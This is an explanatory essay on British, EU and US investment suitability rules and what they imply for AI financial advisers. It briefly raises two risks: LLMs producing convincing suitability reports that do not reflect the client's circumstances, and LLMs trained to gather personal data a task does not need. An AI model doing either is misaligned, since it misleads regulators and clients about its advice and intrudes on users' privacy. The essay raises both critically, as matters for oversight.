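A system that remembers a client's circumstances doesn't need to ask about them every time. The British GPT-4o trial offers some support for this, since its well-being results favoured personalised advice. But remembered facts go out of date. If the client has already paid the deposit, a system that keeps applying the 36% cap costs them £88 a year. Asking whether the payment is still due would fix this and take the client a few seconds.

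Both asking and remembering require people to give up some privacy. Zhang and colleagues warn that companies could use the same training to make LLMs collect personal information that a task does not need. Their scoring rewards only details that belong in the final answer, regardless of how sensitive they are. They recommend that companies limit what an LLM may ask for, audit questions on sensitive subjects and give users a clear way to decline. A company could also later use stored answers for something else, such as selling loans.

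An adviser can count lost privacy as a harm when deciding whom to question. Suppose that revealing an upcoming payment leaves each client 2 units worse off. Asking everyone then gives an average of 9.4 − 2 = 7.4. If the adviser asks only the 26% of clients who bring up withdrawals, and gives the rest plan A, the average is 8.2. Most clients keep their privacy, but 2% of all clients have a payment coming up, never mention withdrawals and receive the plan that harms them.

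## Suitability rules in financial regulation

In Britain, the European Union and the United States, financial firms must find out certain facts about each client before recommending an investment, unlike the adviser in the last example, who could choose which clients to question. If a firm can't get these facts, it generally must not make a recommendation.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has one of the most explicit versions of the procedure. Under the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*, a chapter of its rulebook, an adviser must obtain three kinds of information:

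- the client's knowledge and experience of the type of investment in question
- their financial situation, including their ability to bear losses
- their investment objectives, including their risk tolerance.

"Ability to bear losses" is the rulebook's term for capacity for loss. Where relevant, the adviser must ask about income, property, investments, savings the client can reach quickly and regular financial commitments. The client's objectives include how long they want to hold the investment and what it is for. Someone who has to pay a £35,000 house deposit might not list it as a regular commitment, since it is a single payment, but asking what the money is for should reveal it.

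The adviser must check that the recommendation meets the client's objectives, that the client can afford the risks, and that the client knows enough to understand them. Each requirement is a constraint, so a higher expected return cannot make up for losses the client couldn't afford. The firm must also consider whether an equivalent product would suit the client, taking cost and complexity into account. If it recommends switching investments, it must be able to show that the benefits exceed the costs.

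If the firm doesn't obtain the required information, it must not make a recommendation. The client can still ask the firm to carry out a purchase without advice, but the firm should get that instruction confirmed in writing. Firms may rely on what clients tell them unless they know, or ought to know, that the information is clearly out of date, inaccurate or incomplete.

### How the rules compare

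The British test comes from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services. *Authorisation and operating conditions for investment firms*, the part of the law that contains the test, puts ability to bear losses under the client's financial situation and risk tolerance under their objectives. The more detailed *Assessment of suitability and appropriateness* makes them separate criteria for a recommendation. Firms must also give the client a suitability statement before the transaction, according to the *Consultation Paper* (2018) from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator. ESMA publishes guidelines so that national regulators apply the test in the same way. Its *Guidelines on suitability* lists a stronger duty to consider both risk tolerance and ability to bear losses among MiFID II's changes. ESMA's *Final Report* (2022) revised the guidelines to cover clients' sustainability preferences and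 to reflect a 2020 review of how firms were applying the test.

The older of the two sets of rules for American brokers is *2111. Suitability*, issued by FINRA, the body that oversees them. It requires a broker to have reasonable grounds to believe that a recommendation would suit at least some investors, that it suits this customer, and that a series of recommended trades is not excessive when taken together. The broker judges whether a recommendation suits the customer by their investment profile, which includes age, finances, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon they may need the money) and risk tolerance.

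Regulation Best Interest now applies instead of Rule 2111 whenever a broker makes a recommendation to someone investing for personal or household purposes. The current text, in eCFR's *Regulation best interest*, keeps the same profile and the same three tests, but replaces "suitable" with "in the best interest". It also bars brokers from putting their own interests ahead of the customer's and requires firms to eliminate time-limited sales contests for particular securities. Investment advisers, whom American law treats separately from brokers, owe their clients a fiduciary duty instead. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Bulletin* states that the two standards generally lead to much the same responsibilities. The bulletin has no legal force, but it is the clearest official account of what American firms should do when information is missing.

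| Test | Risk tolerance | Capacity for loss | Missing information | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | In the customer's profile | Finances and liquidity needs in the profile, plus a separate check of financial ability | Broker may leave out a factor only if it is irrelevant | Specific reasons for leaving out a factor |
| Regulation Best Interest | In the customer's profile | Finances and liquidity needs in the profile | SEC staff: generally decline to recommend | SEC staff: consider recording why a missing fact is irrelevant |
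| MiFID II and the British version | Under objectives | Under financial situation, with its own criterion | No recommendation | Suitability statement before the transaction (EU) |

The European and British rules therefore separate the two ideas most clearly. The American profile includes the facts a broker could use to work out capacity for loss, but the term itself does not appear. The SEC's staff come closest when they suggest that, for complex or risky products, firms find out whether the investor can withstand a heightened risk of loss.

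### The "aggressive" client with no reserves

Suppose a client has £6,000 in savings and no other assets, and spends all their pay, including £1,500 a month on essentials. They tick "aggressive" on a risk questionnaire, so the adviser's software sets their risk aversion, γ, to 1. The firm sells a fund of private companies that should return 8 percentage points a year more than a safe account, with a volatility of 25%. Investors cannot withdraw their money for three years. The mean-variance rule gives a share of

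0.08 / (1 × 0.25²) = 128%,

so without borrowing, the optimum is to put in all £6,000. By the formula's measure, this is worth about £290 a year more than the safe account. But the savings could have paid for four months of essentials if the client lost their job, and now they could pay for none.

Under MiFID II and the British rules, the fund matches the client's stated risk tolerance but fails the requirement that the client be financially able to bear the risks. It might also fail the requirement on knowledge and experience, if the client has never owned anything similar, or the one on investment objectives, if the client wants the money for emergencies.

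Under Regulation Best Interest, the fund passes the first test because it could be a good choice for a richer investor. It fails the second because this customer's finances and liquidity needs count as well as their risk tolerance. The third test doesn't apply to a single purchase. A firm following the SEC staff's advice would probably have ruled the fund out earlier, because the staff suggest that firms consider excluding long-term, hard-to-sell investments for investors with a high need for cash.

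Rule 2111 would give the same result in any case it still covered, because the fund fails the customer-specific test. The rule's separate requirement that the customer have the "financial ability to meet such a commitment" might not rule out the fund, because on a narrow reading this client meets it by having the £6,000. A fund that required monthly payments beyond the client's income would clearly fail that requirement.

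*What is suitability?*, by the law firm RPC, objects to an earlier British version of this reasoning. It argues that assessing capacity for loss may encourage paternalism, since customers apparently may not take more risk than they can afford even if they want to. This objection largely does not apply to the current rules, because they restrict what an adviser recommends, and the client can still ask to buy the fund without advice. RPC also points out that someone with little capacity for loss may need high returns to reach their goal. The rules stop the adviser from recommending the fund to such a client, but do not settle whether the client should save more, wait longer or give up the goal.

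### Automated advisers

ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* defines robo-advice as investment advice or portfolio management that a firm provides, wholly or partly, through an automated system that clients use. Under this definition, automation changes how a firm delivers the service, but the suitability test still applies.

In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) reviewed firms' use of AI. Its *AI in financial services* (2026) collects examples of good and poor practice from the FCA's supervision, industry contact and AI testing programmes. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), the examples include checking results across customer groups and deciding who is responsible for a system. They add no new requirements, but firms remain responsible for AI they buy from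 other companies. A bank therefore could not excuse the £6,000 recommendation by blaming the developer of its LLM.

Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the regulator has found failings at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect tougher supervision and enforcement. That figure covers AI use in general, so it does not show how many firms gave unsuitable advice.

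### General-purpose chatbots

Suitability rules may not protect someone who asks ChatGPT or Claude directly for financial advice. EconoTimes reports that the FCA regards general-purpose chatbots as outside its remit, although tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall within it. A client could therefore receive the same recommendation from both kinds of tool, but the rules would protect them only when they used the specialised one.

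In July 2026 the FCA surveyed 666 British adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly thought that AI-generated financial information was regulated. In a separate survey of 5,026 consumers, only 40% realised that they would have no formal route to redress after advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

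The solicitor Gareth Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026) that the FCA's position deserves serious scrutiny, and disputes that users of these tools receive no regulated advice. An official review of AI in retail finance, led by Sheldon Mills, was published in July 2026. According to Skadden's *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), the review found the boundary of regulation broadly sound and did not recommend extending it yet. It did recommend that the FCA examine the effect of general-purpose LLMs within three to six months.

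In October the FCA's head of consumer investments, Sara Woodroffe, said that the regulator would not call for new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser, *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI*, 2026). The FCA has instead asked AI companies for clear and consistent disclaimers, in a speech that month by its chief data officer (Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). A disclaimer could correct the mistaken belief that the advice is regulated, but Greubel and colleagues' experiment with a bank's chatbot suggests that it may not make people more careful.

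The American rules also depend on who gives the advice and what it contains. Regulation Best Interest applies to brokers, dealers and the people who work for them, so as worded it does not cover an AI company that is none of these. Whether such a company could count as an investment adviser is a separate legal question. Rule 2111 excludes general information and allocation models that rest on accepted theory and disclose their assumptions, if they recommend no particular security. A broker covered by that rule could therefore show a client such a model portfolio, with 62% in stocks, without having to check whether it suited them.

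### Suitability as a model for AI advice

These rules can be used to reject bad advice without a theory of welfare, and AI designers could learn from this. A hedonist and an objective list theorist could agree that the £6,000 fund is wrong for its client, and the adviser needs only a few facts to see this. The Financial Services Authority likewise judged client files unsuitable without first deciding what makes a life go well.

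The rules also let an adviser conclude that no available option is good enough. An optimiser that has to choose from a fixed set of options always returns one, even if all of them are poor. The SEC staff warn that the most appropriate product on a firm's limited list may still not be in the investor's best interest, and that the firm should then recommend none of them. The FCA has a similar rule. An AI adviser could use an optimiser to rank the plans and a suitability test to reject any whose failure the client could not afford. It would still need the ranking, because many plans may be suitable. For a client with £40,000, a γ of 2 and no payments coming up, both 50% and 70% in stocks might pass the test.

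A firm can also follow the procedure without thinking about the client. The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. Investment Week's *How to understand risk tolerance* reports that the Financial Services Authority found serious shortcomings in many advisers' processes, so having a process was evidently not enough. The rules also let firms rely on clients' answers unless those answers are clearly wrong, and an answer about risk can look reasonable even if the client would answer differently next time. The FCA requires firms to identify and reduce the limitations of their risk questionnaires, but a firm that only files the completed form has not done so.

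LLMs could make this problem worse, because they can write a convincing suitability report in seconds, whether or not the client's circumstances affected the recommendation. A regulator would learn more from submitting two client profiles that differ only in their reserves, and checking whether the recommendation changes, than from reading the report.

### People who receive no advice

Detailed checks take time, and a rule that forbids unsuitable advice doesn't help someone who gets no advice. The FCA's *PS25/22* (2025) estimates that about 23 million people in Britain are poorly served by the existing markets for advice and guidance. The estimate doesn't show how much of this "advice gap" is due to suitability rules, since cost and lack of interest may also keep people away. On the earlier figures, someone with £40,000 and a γ of 2 who goes without advice and leaves everything in cash gives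 up the equivalent of £494 a year.

The FCA's main response is targeted support, which began on 6 April 2026. It lets firms suggest products or actions to groups of people with common characteristics, without assessing each person's suitability. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA near-final rules on new targeted support for pensions* (2025) notes that firms must still follow the rules on product design and the Consumer Duty, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for customers. Investment International's *FCA confirms introduction of targeted support from spring 2026* (2025) reports that firms must also have reasonable grounds to think the suggestion will leave the client in a "better position" than no support would. According to Linklaters' *Target support is coming*, firms do not have to monitor what happens to each customer afterwards.

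A suggestion can help people even when it isn't the best plan for each of them. Suppose a firm suggests a fund with 31% in stocks to people who each have £40,000 in cash. This is the best plan for someone with a γ of 4. Someone with a γ of 2 gets £370 of the possible £494 a year, and someone with a γ of 1 gets 44% of the possible benefit. But a person who has to pay £38,000 for a house next year could miss the payment after a crash. The firm may include this person if it selects people only by age and savings, but it would exclude them if it also asked about large payments. The "aggressive" client with £6,000 would face the same danger if the firm defined the group by appetite for risk.

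By December 2026, 19 firms had permission to offer targeted support (Wraight, 2026, *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*). That month the FCA also published final rules, in *PS26/27* (2026), to make it easier to give personal advice on a single decision, such as how to invest some savings. Most of the rules take effect on 2 June 2027. The advice must still be suitable, but the firm needs to consider only information relevant to the advice and does not have to use a detailed risk questionnaire. The FCA expects this to help hundreds of thousands of people, less than 5% of the 23 million.

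Before the rules were final, Dowding and Coates (2026), in *Simpler advice rules should not mean simpler client understanding*, warned that firms might treat parts of knowing the client as optional. The danger depends on which questions firms drop. A client who asks only which fund to buy may still have a house deposit to pay, and the adviser should ask about it because it is plainly relevant. Shortening the risk questionnaire also makes the result less reliable, since one answer is less reliable than the average of several. A firm that keeps only one question should therefore give the answer less weight in its advice.
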